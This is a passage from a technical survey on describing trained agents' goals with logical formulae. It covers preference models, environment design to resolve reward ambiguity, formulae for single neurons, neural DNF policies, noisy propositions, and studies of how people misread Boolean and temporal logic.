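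The agents chose between pairs of objects fairly consistently, although their training did not specify how to choose. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as depending only on the difference between the two objects' scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs.

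These results suggest that an agent's behaviour can reveal stable preferences, but the preferences don't look much like a Boolean formula. "Red ∧ cross" divides the objects into two groups, while the scores rank them. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but colour mattered more with the yellow gem, so there is no general rule about which half of a conjunction an agent will learn.

The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After training on a second target, the agents kept some preference for features of the first, even those the second target didn't share. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. So two agents can finish training on the same target and still have different preferences, and a formula fitted to the final task would not capture the difference.

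A training record may be useful evidence when behaviour is ambiguous. Brown and Young built a simple model that simulates how a few hidden preferences change during training, and it predicted the agents' choices in new mazes well. Whether this works outside small mazes is an open question.

### Pawn and bishop, with or without the queen

In ChessWorld, "pawn ∧ bishop" and "queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop" are true on exactly the same squares. No number of runs on the original board can distinguish them, whatever we assume about the king's planning. Giuri and colleagues' dictionary would return the first formula because shorter conjunctions are added before longer ones.

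We would learn nothing by removing the queen if the king had been trained on this board for a single goal. Giuri and colleagues define the state as the square's coordinates, so this king has no information about the pieces. It would walk to the same place without the queen, and also without the queen, pawn and bishop. Neither formula guides it, so its unchanged path without the queen isn't evidence for "pawn ∧ bishop".

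The question has an interesting answer only if the king sees the pieces and has trained on many layouts. Even then, removing the queen is a poor test, because "Queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop" would be true nowhere. No move would help a king pursuing that formula, so it might go to the old squares out of habit. A better test would use a layout in which each formula has a different target.

The pawn is on d4, the bishop on d2 and the queen on c8, and the rook and the knight are off the board. The pawn and the bishop both attack c3 and e3, but the queen attacks c3 and not e3. The king starts on g1, two moves from e3 and four from c3.

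| What guides the king | Queen removed from the old board | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| pawn ∧ bishop | Old squares | Stops on e3 |
| queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop | No target | Continues to c3 |
| The location of the old squares | Old squares | Old squares |

The new layout separates all three candidates we thought of, provided that the old squares are somewhere else, but it may not separate others. For example, "queen ∧ pawn ∧ ¬rook" also fits the original board and predicts c3 on the new one, just like "queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop". To tell those two apart, we need another layout with a square that the queen and the pawn attack but the bishop does not.

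### Choosing environments systematically

Amin and Singh turn this kind of testing into a general method. They call ambiguity representational when it comes from changes to the reward that never affect what the agent should do, such as doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each. This kind is harmless. Experimental ambiguity arises when two rewards both fit the behaviour in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and observing the agent in new environments can remove it.

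In the extreme case, the experimenter can rewire the environment so that any action leads to any state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter infers the state's reward from the odds at which the agent switches. With d states, the number of experiments needed to find every reward to within ε grows only with log(d/ε).

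Boolean goals are even easier to identify. Every square is worth either 1 or 0, so a single experiment with even odds sorts all the remaining squares, because the agent stays if its square is a goal and gambles if it isn't. On a chessboard, it takes six experiments to find a best square, six to find a worst one, and one more to sort the rest.

In a more realistic setting, the experimenter can only add or remove walls. Amin and Singh simulated this on a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 on one square, 1 on five others and 0 elsewhere. With the best method that used only one maze, the error on the worst square averaged more than 5, so they choose a series of mazes, each intended to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible.

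This resolves much of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described, but Amin and Singh change only how the agent can move between states, not the states themselves. If two formulae are true on the same squares, they give the same rewards in every such experiment, so the chess pair would remain tied after all thirteen. The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally in each new environment. A trained network that has only ever seen ordinary king moves would probably move badly on a rewired board, and its choices there would reflect the limits of its skill, not its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that no number of environments is enough if the agent may be systematically irrational.

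### Reporting every formula that fits

If the evidence can't select one formula, a program could report all those that fit. For the {queen, pawn, bishop} set, the full list would be enormous, but it becomes manageable if we restrict it to conjunctions. Only ten fit, and eight of these merely add conditions to one of the other two:

- pawn ∧ bishop
- queen ∧ pawn ∧ ¬rook

A reader who sees both formulas can see that the queen's role is unsettled, which "pawn ∧ bishop" alone would hide. The list also shows which layouts are worth testing, but not which formula guides the king. It can contain "go to this corner of the board" only if somebody has supplied a proposition for that corner.

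Often the choice doesn't matter. Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every remaining candidate leads to the same result in the intended use. All ten conjunctions give the same predictions as long as the pieces stay where they are, so someone who only wants to know where the king will go on this board can use any of them.

### How goal-directed is the policy?

All these methods assume that the policy has a goal. Langosco and colleagues propose checking this by comparing two explanations of a run, one a mixture of agents pursuing various goals and the other a mixture of arbitrary policies with no particular goal. They tested this in a small grid where each candidate goal was a single square. A policy that reliably walked to the wrong square was judged goal-directed with probability 0.9999, as was one that reliably found the right square. A policy that had memorised one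 route and got stuck elsewhere scored 0.07.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it needs a sensible list of goals to start from. The accompanying definition of goal misgeneralisation requires that the agent be goal-directed and earn a low reward, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, it doesn't specify how low.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a graded measure, which is roughly how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a king always makes the same one of its nine moves in a given position. A goal that predicts this move with certainty scores ln 9, or about 2.2. One that gives the move a probability of one half scores about 1.5, and one that predicts no better than guessing scores zero. This measure has a natural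 zero, unlike the divergence between a target policy and a newly trained one, so a score near zero can show that even the best available formula explains very little.

Any such measure has to exclude the goal "do whatever the policy does", which would predict every policy perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by letting the goal depend on states but not on actions, a condition that a formula about squares also meets. But a formula can score highly without being the right one. On the original board, "pawn ∧ bishop" and "queen ∧ pawn ∧ bishop" get the same score, and their score could be close to perfect even for the king that sees only coordinates. MacDermott and colleagues hope to go beyond behaviour by applying the measure to goals defined on a network's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output.

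## Whether the propositions match what the policy represents

A formula can use only propositions from a given list, and people usually write that list, whether the goal set comes from an instruction, a value function or behaviour. In CoinRun, "move right" described the agent better than any set of places, but a search over formulas built from "coin", "wall" and "end" could not have found it.

If a policy responds to a feature that is missing from the list of propositions, the formula for its goal may become very long. Or a short formula may fit because a listed proposition happens to be true in the same places as the missing feature. An engineer will probably notice the long formula, but the short one looks correct.

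### What a missing feature does to the formula

Suppose an agent on an 8 × 8 board heads for the diagonal that runs from one corner to the opposite one. The list has a proposition for each column, c₁ to c₈, and one for each row, r₁ to r₈. The shortest DNF for the diagonal is

(c₁ ∧ r₁) ∨ (c₂ ∧ r₂) ∨ … ∨ (c₈ ∧ r₈),

which has eight terms and sixteen literals. A term that is true on two diagonal squares is also true where the column of one meets the row of the other, and that square is off the diagonal. Each diagonal square therefore needs its own term, and one literal is never enough to single out a square. If the list included "diagonal", one literal would do.

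The long formula is exact on this board but not on a bigger board. If we add a ninth row and column, an agent that recognises diagonals will treat the new corner as a goal, although the formula is false there.

For the other case, imagine a robot that goes to bright places. The list contains "window" but not "bright". In the building where the robot trained, the bright squares are exactly the ones next to a window, so the shortest exact formula is "window". If somebody switches on a lamp in a windowless corridor, the robot will go to the lamp. Reporting every formula that fits would have revealed the ambiguity in the earlier example of the door and the mat, but it wouldn't here, because no formula over this list means "bright".

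### When a long formula is a useful sign

A fallback to a long DNF may be unrelated to the list of propositions. ChessWorld's dictionary gave twenty literals for "pawn ∨ (queen ∧ rook)" only because no template had that shape. Using an exact minimiser rules out a missing template as the cause. Goals that need "exclusive or" also have long DNFs, and so do goal sets that contain a few mislabelled states.

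Even after exact minimisation, a long formula shows that the listed propositions describe the set badly, but it is only weak evidence that a better proposition exists. The diagonal argument applies to any eight squares with no two in the same row or column. There are 40,320 such sets, and each needs sixteen literals, although most have no pattern that anyone would name. To find out whether a better proposition exists, an engineer has to look at the states, guess what they have in common, and test the guess where it disagrees with the long formula, as on the larger board.

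If two states share an assignment but only one of them is a goal, as with SOPGOL's yellow box and yellow ball, that is much stronger evidence that the list lacks a proposition. It must lack one unless the goal set is wrong. The robot that likes bright places shows neither sign, so only changing its surroundings can reveal the missing proposition.

### Formulae for single neurons

Some of the best evidence about missing propositions comes from networks that recognise images. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulae that describe when a single neuron fires. They studied 512 neurons in a network trained to recognise scenes, using pictures in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts such as "water", "bed" or "blue". The 1,105 concepts served as the propositions. A neuron counted as firing at the 0.5 per cent of positions where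 its activation was highest.

The overlap score of a formula is the number of positions where the neuron fires and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. Suppose the neuron fires at 100 positions and the formula is true at 100. If both happen at 50 of the same positions, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

The beam search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then repeatedly extends each with another concept using "and", "or" and "not", keeping the ten best each time, up to a chosen length. The average score rose by 68 per cent, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulae with up to ten concepts, and gained little after that. The fit is still poor. If the neuron and the formula each pick out 100 positions, a score of 0.099 means that they share only 18.

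#### Vertical rails

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the neurons by eye and judged that 88 responded to something meaningful. For 28 of these, the words in the formula seemed unrelated, but the pictures had something in common. One neuron had the formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape", but judging by the pictures, it seemed to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. As with the diagonal, an "or" of unrelated items seems to stand in for one missing proposition. Showing the network another object with vertical rails, such as a picket fence, would test this.

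Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using propositions that covered only individual words, parts of speech and how many words the two sentences shared. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron fired, with a correlation of −0.60. In the image network the correlation was +0.31. They explain that simple facts about words can describe only crude shortcuts, so the neurons that the formulas fit well are the ones that rely on shortcuts.

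#### Using the formula to change the output

To test the formulae, Mu and Andreas edited inputs by hand. One neuron that contributed to the answer "swimming hole" had the formula "(water or river) and not blue". When they made the water blue, the network changed its answer to "grotto", and so did several other networks. Another neuron contributed to the answer "clean room" but also responded to igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor produced the answer "clean room". In the sentence network, one neuron detected "nobody" and pushed the answer towards "contradiction". Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" triggered this neuron, although the new sentence didn't contradict the sentence it was paired with.

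These edits show that a formula can help a person predict the network's mistakes. They are weaker evidence about the neuron itself, because blue water also changes the input to all the other neurons. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) criticises them for not checking that the explanations reflect what the model does.

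### How far the searches fell short

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards any partial formula that scores badly at first. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that is guaranteed to find it. The search calculates upper and lower limits on the score that each partial formula's extensions could reach. It drops a partial formula if the upper limit is below a score that some other formula is certain to reach.

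The guarantee covers formulae that add one new concept at a time with "and", "or" or "and not", here up to three concepts. It therefore excludes formulae such as "(a and b) or (c and d)". The table compares the two searches on three image networks, with scores averaged over the neurons for which the searches returned different formulae.

| Network | Beam search not optimal | Score, beam search | Score, optimal |
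|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search often missed the best formula, but the formulas it found fit almost as well. The poor fit therefore has some other cause, such as missing concepts, the limit of three concepts per formula, the threshold for counting a neuron as firing, or neurons with no simple meaning. In this setting, the optimal search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as plain beam search, while beam search guided by good estimates took about two minutes.

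Some of the differences are ties between formulas that disagree only on cases missing from the data. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", and the optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". Their scores are equal because no picture shows a ball pit in a dining room. La Rosa and Gilpin call the second formula correct, since the first contains a condition that the data never test. But the second also makes an untested prediction, that the neuron would fire at a ball pit in a dining room. Pasting a ball pit into a picture of a dining room, as Mu and Andreas did with the igloo, would show whether it does.

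### Neurons in trained agents

The state of a simulated spacecraft is a list of numbers, without the labelled concepts that come with image datasets. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) derive the propositions from the agent's own value function. Their program divides the range of each state variable at the points that best separate high-value states from low-value ones. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent has to land on a pad, this gave four intervals per variable. The cuts for height, for example, were at 0.52, 0.91 and 1.37.

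A beam search then found formulae for the neurons, and some of them fitted almost perfectly. One neuron fired when both legs were on the ground, with an overlap score of 0.984. Another scored 0.999 with this formula, in which ω is the angular velocity, v is the horizontal velocity and y is the height:

((ω₁ ∨ v₃) ∧ ¬right leg) ∨ v₄ ∨ y₄

The subscripts number the intervals from lowest to highest, and "right leg" means that the right leg is touching the ground.

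We can't compare these scores with the 0.099 for image neurons. A formula that is always true gets a score equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires. That score is 0.005 for the image neurons but 0.9 for a neuron active in 90 per cent of states. A formula that joins several broad conditions with "or" can therefore score well without being very informative.

Jiang and colleagues describe the second neuron as a monitor of "high-energy" states, those with great height or speed. But the interval for v₃, from −0.34 to 0.48, includes zero, so the formula is also true of a lander sinking slowly and vertically just above the pad.

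Taking the cuts from the value function makes them somewhat less arbitrary, but each proposition still concerns a single variable. When to brake depends on both height and speed. If a neuron responds to a combination of the two, its formula still has to approximate a diagonal boundary with many small rectangles.

Jiang and colleagues tested the formulae by changing the state. One neuron was active when the lander was to the right of the pad and contributed to firing the left engine. When they changed the lander's horizontal position from 0.27 to −0.24, the neuron switched off and the agent fired the main engine instead. They take this as causal evidence, but moving the lander changes the input to every neuron. Changing only that neuron's activation, with the lander left in place, would be a better test.

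Network structure also matters. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, overlap fell as the networks became wider, even though all of them solved the task, which is partly why they chose a small network for the analysis. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) fitted a decision tree to each neuron in several robot policies. In simulated running, describing a neuron took 5.7 cases on average in an ordinary fully connected network, compared with 3.9 in a compact design called a neural circuit policy. The state variables were the same for both, so a longer description doesn't necessarily mean that a proposition is missing.

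### Networks made of logical terms

Another approach is to build the policy out of logical terms, so formulae don't have to be matched to neurons afterwards. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains policies with a layer of "and" units followed by a layer of "or" units. Each input is 1 for true and −1 for false. A unit for "p ∧ q ∧ ¬r" has weights of 6, 6 and −6 and adds a constant of −12. If all three literals are true, the total is 18 − 12 = 6, and the unit counts as true because the total is positive. If one literal is false, the total is −6 and the unit counts as false.

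The weights can take any value during training, and a program later rounds them to −6, 0 or 6 to obtain rules. These rules specify which action to take in which situation, but not the goal. When the policy needs to choose at random, the program leaves the second layer unrounded, and the rules give a probability for each action.

| Task | Ordinary network | Neural DNF | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
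| Corridor with a limited view | −14.3 | −14.2 | −15.4 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Corridor with doors | −8.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 |

The table gives the average total reward. In the first three tasks, actions were drawn at random from the policy's probabilities. In Blackjack, the win rate fell from 42.8 per cent for the ordinary network to 42.2 for the neural DNF and 40.8 after rounding, so rounding lowered it more than the logical structure did.

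The averages don't show some failures. In Taxi, where the agent collects a passenger and drives to a hotel, Baugh and colleagues couldn't train the neural DNF directly, so they trained it to copy an ordinary network. After rounding, two of the ten policies sometimes failed to finish within 200 steps. In the corridor with doors, 25 of 32 training runs produced usable rules.

An experiment by Baugh and colleagues is also strong evidence that the rules control the agent. They changed the door task so that the agent had to operate the goal square instead of entering it. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed the new one. They then edited the rules and converted them back into a network, which solved the new task in the fewest possible steps without retraining.

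#### The wrong vocabulary

In Taxi, a poor list of propositions makes the rules long. The agent observes only a state number from 0 to 499, which encodes the taxi's position, the passenger's location and the destination, and each number is a proposition. "The passenger is in the taxi" is true in 100 states, so a DNF needs 100 literals to express it. The rules that Baugh and colleagues print for Taxi include long lists of excluded state numbers. Here the long formulae are a useful sign that propositions are missing, because anyone who knows how the numbers encode the state can supply them.

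In Blackjack, the list of propositions has one for each total a hand can have, but none for "at least 17". One policy became 201 rules for choosing actions, plus 37 that define the terms in them. Missing propositions may not be the only reason for so many rules, since the policy also gives slightly different probabilities in many situations.

#### Why rounding changes the policy

*Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the loss to units that contain several rules at once. For example, an "and" unit might have inputs a to e, weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6, and a constant of −12. It is true when a and e are false and at least two of "b is false", "c is false" and "d is true" hold, which four assignments satisfy. Rounding all the weights up to size 6 gives a rule that requires all five conditions, and only one of the four assignments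 satisfies it.

Their solution is to split the unit into three, one for each pair of the weaker conditions. They tested it on ten classification datasets using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. On a mushroom dataset, rounding lowered the score by 0.316 and splitting lowered it by 0.029. Splitting lost less than rounding on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was a forest cover dataset, where another network generated the propositions. The time needed for splitting grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a unit. The tests also didn't include policies.

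### Learned labelling functions

In the corridor with doors, the agent sees a small grid of cells, and part of the network learns to turn this grid into propositions. The propositions have names like "a₃", so a reader learns little from a rule such as "if a₃, operate the door" without knowing what a₃ means. Baugh, Dickens and Russo use an optimiser to define each proposition in terms of the raw cells, but the optimiser isn't guaranteed to find a definition. In the later paper on splitting units, the propositions for numerical inputs are easier to read. Each has the form "this measurement is above 0.4", with a cut-off that the network learns.

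A learned labelling function can also detect a familiar proposition, such as "hazard", from camera images. The name is then clear, but the detector makes mistakes, and temporal formulae are very sensitive to them. Suppose a detector wrongly reports a hazard in 2 per cent of safe states, independently at each step. A safe run of 20 steps will then appear to violate G ¬hazard with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and a safe run of 100 steps with probability of about 87 per cent. A search that requires the formula to be true of every wanted run will drop G ¬hazard, even if the policy never enters a hazard. The same errors make F hazard appear true.

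*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses this problem for reward machines, which are automata that also specify the reward at each step. Earlier methods for learning them assumed a perfect labelling function. The paper's method, PROB-IRM, learns the automaton from uncertain propositions, using a rule learner that tolerates wrong examples. While the agent acts, the program keeps a probability for each stage it might be in, and it learns a new automaton when the current one fails to recognise a run. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also separates the perfect labelling function from the noisy one, and samples several definite traces from each uncertain trace. If the detector gives "hazard" a probability of 0.1 at one step, about one in ten sampled traces will contain "hazard" at that step.

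Such methods work best when the errors are random, because the evidence from many runs can outweigh them. Systematic errors are harder to handle. Suppose a detector always mistakes dark shadows for water, and a robot avoids dark patches whether they are water or shadow. Then G ¬water fits every recorded run, and more runs will only make it look more certain. Checking the detector against hand-made labels would reveal the mistake, provided the labelled examples include shadows on dry ground.

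## Whether people understand the formulae

A faithful formula over the right propositions is of little use if people misread it. Someone understands a formula if they can tell which assignments or runs satisfy it. To predict the policy, they also need the formula to be faithful, and they have to work out how an agent would pursue it on a particular map. Trust is separate from both understanding and prediction. "F coin" is easy to understand, but someone who trusted it as a description of the CoinRun agent's goal would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

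### Are shorter formulae easier?

The best-known evidence on whether people understand the formulae comes from the psychologist Jacob Feldman's 2000 paper, *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. Feldman showed participants artificial objects that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, sorted into members and non-members of a category, then asked them to classify the objects one at a time. Across 41 logically distinct types of category, people had more trouble with a category the longer its shortest formula was.

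He also tested most of the categories with members and non-members swapped. The shortest formula has the same number of literals either way, but people found the version with fewer members easier to learn.

Later work weakened the link with length. Take these two categories:

- (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b)
- (a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ c)

Both formulae have four literals, but in a 1961 experiment Roger Shepard and colleagues found the first category easier to learn. Feldman's approximate minimisation method gave the second category six literals, a value Ronaldo Vigo corrected in 2006 along with several others. Perhaps people notice that a and b always match in the first category, which would have a very short description in a grammar with a symbol for "same". Geoffrey Goodwin and Philip Johnson-Laird argued in 2011 that difficulty depends less on length than on how many separate possibilities a person has to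 keep in mind.

Feldman's participants also never saw a formula, since they learned each category from examples. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019), Serena Booth, Christian Muise and Julie Shah had people read logically equivalent formulae that explained an agent's decisions in different forms, and measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood them. The decisions concerned highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game called chopsticks. Understanding depended on the subject, the size of the formula and the presence of negated connectives, as in "not (a or b)". The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability poorly predicted how well people understood the formulae.

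This gives no reason to prefer DNF for its own sake. "Rook ∧ (bishop ∨ knight)" is shorter than its DNF, and probably no harder to read. The result for negated connectives suggests that negated complements, such as "¬(queen ∨ rook ∨ knight ∨ bishop)" from ChessWorld's dictionary, may be hard to read. Moving the "not" inwards gives "¬queen ∧ ¬rook ∧ ¬knight ∧ ¬bishop", which has the same four literals but seven operators instead of four. A program that picks the formula with the fewest operators will therefore choose the form that people are likely to find harder. In the example of the five gates, moving the "not" inwards gives back "each gate has a guard or a lock", which is easy to read but isn't a DNF.

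### Misreading temporal formulae

A person can translate a temporal formula into English without understanding it, for example by turning "red U green" into "red until green". *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) therefore also asked people whether particular runs satisfied a formula. The study developed its questions from a first round with 90 students. It then surveyed 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 later students who explained their reasoning aloud.

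Someone reading a readout has to understand a formula but does not have to write one. When asked to describe a formula in English, the two groups of students got 23 and 24 per cent of their answers wrong, and the researchers 15 per cent. Writing a formula for an English sentence was harder. Both student groups got 47 per cent of their answers wrong, and the researchers 28 per cent.

Some of the mistakes would lead a reader to badly misread a policy's goal. About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11, thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. In ChessWorld, "¬knight U rook" requires the king to reach a rook square eventually, but a reader who believes this will see only a ban on knight squares.

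Another common mistake is to read an "always" into a formula that doesn't contain one. "Queen → X rook" concerns only the first step of the run, but many readers would take it as a rule for every step. Four of the researchers made this mistake with a single formula of the same kind. A few people also misread formulae like "F G queen", thinking they were false of a king that enters the queen's squares, leaves, and later returns for good.

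#### How much teaching helps

In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report later surveys of people with very different amounts of training. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | People | Judging a run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, after reading a textbook | 31 | 27 | 48 | 66 |
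| Novices, after a lecture as well | 24 | 20 | 39 | 63 |
| Students on a specialist course, 2023 | 22 | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 18 | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Respondents from a research symposium | 24 | 8 | 20 | 34 |

The questions differed between groups, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The novices' second set was harder, which may hide some of the lecture's benefit. Even the specialist students, who had lectures and exercises on this logic, misdescribed about one formula in six.

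The specialists and researchers answered questions about finite runs, which can mislead readers in ways that infinite runs don't. On an infinite run, "G X red" means that red is true at every step after the first. No finite run can satisfy this formula, because the last step has no next step. Many methods that fit formulae to recorded runs use finite runs, so people reading the formulae need to know which version of the logic applies.

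Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) used these findings to build an online tutor, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. It creates wrong answers by applying known misconceptions to a formula, for example by deleting a G. By April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent wrong, most often because of a missing or imagined "always". These figures show which mistakes persist but don't measure how much people learned from the tutor. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches people to read simple temporal formulae, but doesn't establish how well it works.

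### Checking what a formula permits

Someone who reads a policy's goal usually wants to know whether it could lead to anything bad. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can work this out. They first looked for earlier evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

Their own experiment had 62 participants, some from formal methods research groups. Each participant judged 30 formulae in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical conditions and time limits to LTL. The formulae restricted the routes a blue team could take in a grid game of capture the flag. A formula was valid if blue won on every route that satisfied it. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no route satisfied it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

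On average, participants got 45 per cent right. Half of the formulae were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer. Most of their answers about valid formulae were right, but they were usually wrong about formulae that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning route and stopped when they found it. In ChessWorld, a reader might approve "F queen" after imagining a safe route to the queen's squares, although the formula also permits a route across the knight's squares.

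People more familiar with formal methods scored only modestly better, with a correlation of 0.28. Formula length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, had no significant effect, although mistakes tended to be slightly more common on longer and more deeply nested formulae. This doesn't refute the case for short formulae, because the experiment compared different formulae rather than long and short versions of the same one, and even the shortest was much longer than "pawn ∧ bishop".

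A follow-up experiment from the same laboratory tried to make people engage more closely with the formulae. Each of the 55 participants judged ten formulae valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. A control group simply answered. Two other groups first had to draw three winning routes to call a formula valid, or one losing route to call it invalid. One of these groups also got feedback on whether its routes satisfied the formula.

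The control group scored 62 per cent, and the groups that drew routes scored 66 without feedback and 67 with it. These differences were not statistically significant, although the drawing groups took about twice as long. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the formula they were supposed to illustrate. But when a formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They may have drawn three winning routes and concluded that there were no losing ones.

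### AI-Interpret

If an exact formula is too long or too hard to use, one can accept a simpler formula that matches the policy less well. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) introduces AI-Interpret, a program that makes this trade-off explicitly, and reports tests of its results on people.

The policies came from a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths. Twelve points on the tree hide rewards or losses, and before choosing a path, the player can pay a dollar to click on any point and reveal what it hides. Each policy specifies which point to reveal next and when to stop. The program's 14,206 propositions describe a possible click and what the player knows so far, such as "this point is on the highest level among those still hidden".

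AI-Interpret works as follows:

1. It records what the policy does and groups similar decisions into clusters.
2. It searches for DNFs that are true of the clicks the policy made and false of worse clicks it could have made. It tries conjunctions of up to one proposition, then up to two, and so on up to five.
3. It plays the game 100,000 times with each formula, choosing at random among the clicks the formula allows, and records the average reward.
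4. It keeps the formulae whose reward is within 2.5 percentage points of the best one, as a share of the policy's own reward, and picks the one with the fewest propositions.
5. If that formula earns at least 70 per cent of the policy's reward, the program returns it. Otherwise it discards the cluster that contributes least to a good description, and starts the search again.

Suppose formulae with one, three and six propositions earn 93, 95 and 96 per cent of the policy's reward. The program returns the three-proposition formula, but with a tolerance of five points it would return the one-proposition formula. The tolerance therefore determines how much reward can be given up for a shorter formula, while the 70 per cent rule only sets a minimum.

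"Match" here means earning a similar reward, which is weaker than making the same choices. On average, the final formulae in the program's tests drew on only 59 per cent of the recorded decisions. Leaving out the rest makes sense for a decision aid, because a player loses little by ignoring rare situations. But a readout with the same omissions could miss the situations in which the policy does something unexpected.

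AI-Interpret worked because it discarded some of the decisions. It found a formula in all 120 test runs. The method it builds on, which has to explain all the decisions, found one in fewer than a third of runs, and a version that discarded decisions at random found one in fewer than half.

#### Do people play better with the rules?

Skirzyński and colleagues turned three of the formulae into flowcharts by hand, rewriting the propositions as questions and improving the wording after pilot tests. In the first version of the game, the largest rewards are at the top of the tree. The rule is to reveal points there until a 48 appears, then stop. In the second, the largest rewards are at the bottom, and in the third, rewards are the same size throughout.

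The table gives median results for players without and with a flowchart. "Agreement" is the percentage of a player's clicks that followed the rule, with a penalty for too few clicks.

| Version | Players | Agreement, without / with | Score, without / with | Score of the rule | Score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest at the top | 157 | 47 / 74 | 33.3 / 36.8 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Largest at the bottom | 146 | 45 / 66 | 22.9 / 24.5 | 28.5 | 30.1 |
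| Same throughout | 119 | 34 / 54 | 4.0 / 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

The flowcharts raised agreement in all three versions. They significantly raised the score in the first and third, but not in the second, where most people's habit of looking at the nearest rewards first already works well. In a fourth experiment with 440 players across all three versions, players given flowcharts had a median score of 20.1, against 14.3 for players given feedback on whether their first move was right.

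The last two columns show how shortening the policy to a rule affects reward. In the third version, the rule earns 2.3 points less than the policy, and players with the flowchart earned about 0.8 less than the rule, so most of the loss came from simplifying the policy. In the first version, the rule earns only 0.8 points less than the policy, and players lost about 2.4 more by not following it perfectly. A longer rule might recover some of the lost reward in the third version, but players might also follow it less well. The experiments don't compare rules of different lengths for the same policy, so they don't show which length best balances the rule's reward against how well players follow it.

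The results also don't show that people can read a DNF, since the players saw questions in plain English. Players with a flowchart earned their bonus for following it, while the others earned theirs for scoring well, so part of the difference in agreement may reflect willingness to follow the flowchart rather than understanding of it. The rules also specify which click to make, as "go up or right" specified which move to make in the muddy grid, but they don't state the policy's goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible after paying for the clicks.

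### Putting formulae into plain language

Rewriting each formula by hand isn't practical for a large number of policies. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2021) automated this step for a similar game. Their program produces a formula that describes how people plan, then translates it into English using a dictionary that pairs each logical building block with a phrase. Its descriptions of four strategies were about as easy to understand as ones researchers had written. But somebody has to write the dictionary for each new environment.

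General translators do less well. Prasad and colleagues' tutor recognises some common patterns, and turns G(p → F q) into "whenever p holds, eventually q will hold". It translates everything else operator by operator, so F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". Prasad and colleagues themselves call such output confusing and unnatural. Better English wouldn't remove the whole difficulty, because the formula is true of any run in which n is false at some step, whatever z does, and few readers would notice this from either the formula or the English.

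Smooth translations can introduce errors. The formula "¬knight U rook" allows the king to arrive on a square belonging to both pieces, but the translation "Reach a rook square without standing on a knight square" rules this out. A correct translation needs the awkward addition "before then".

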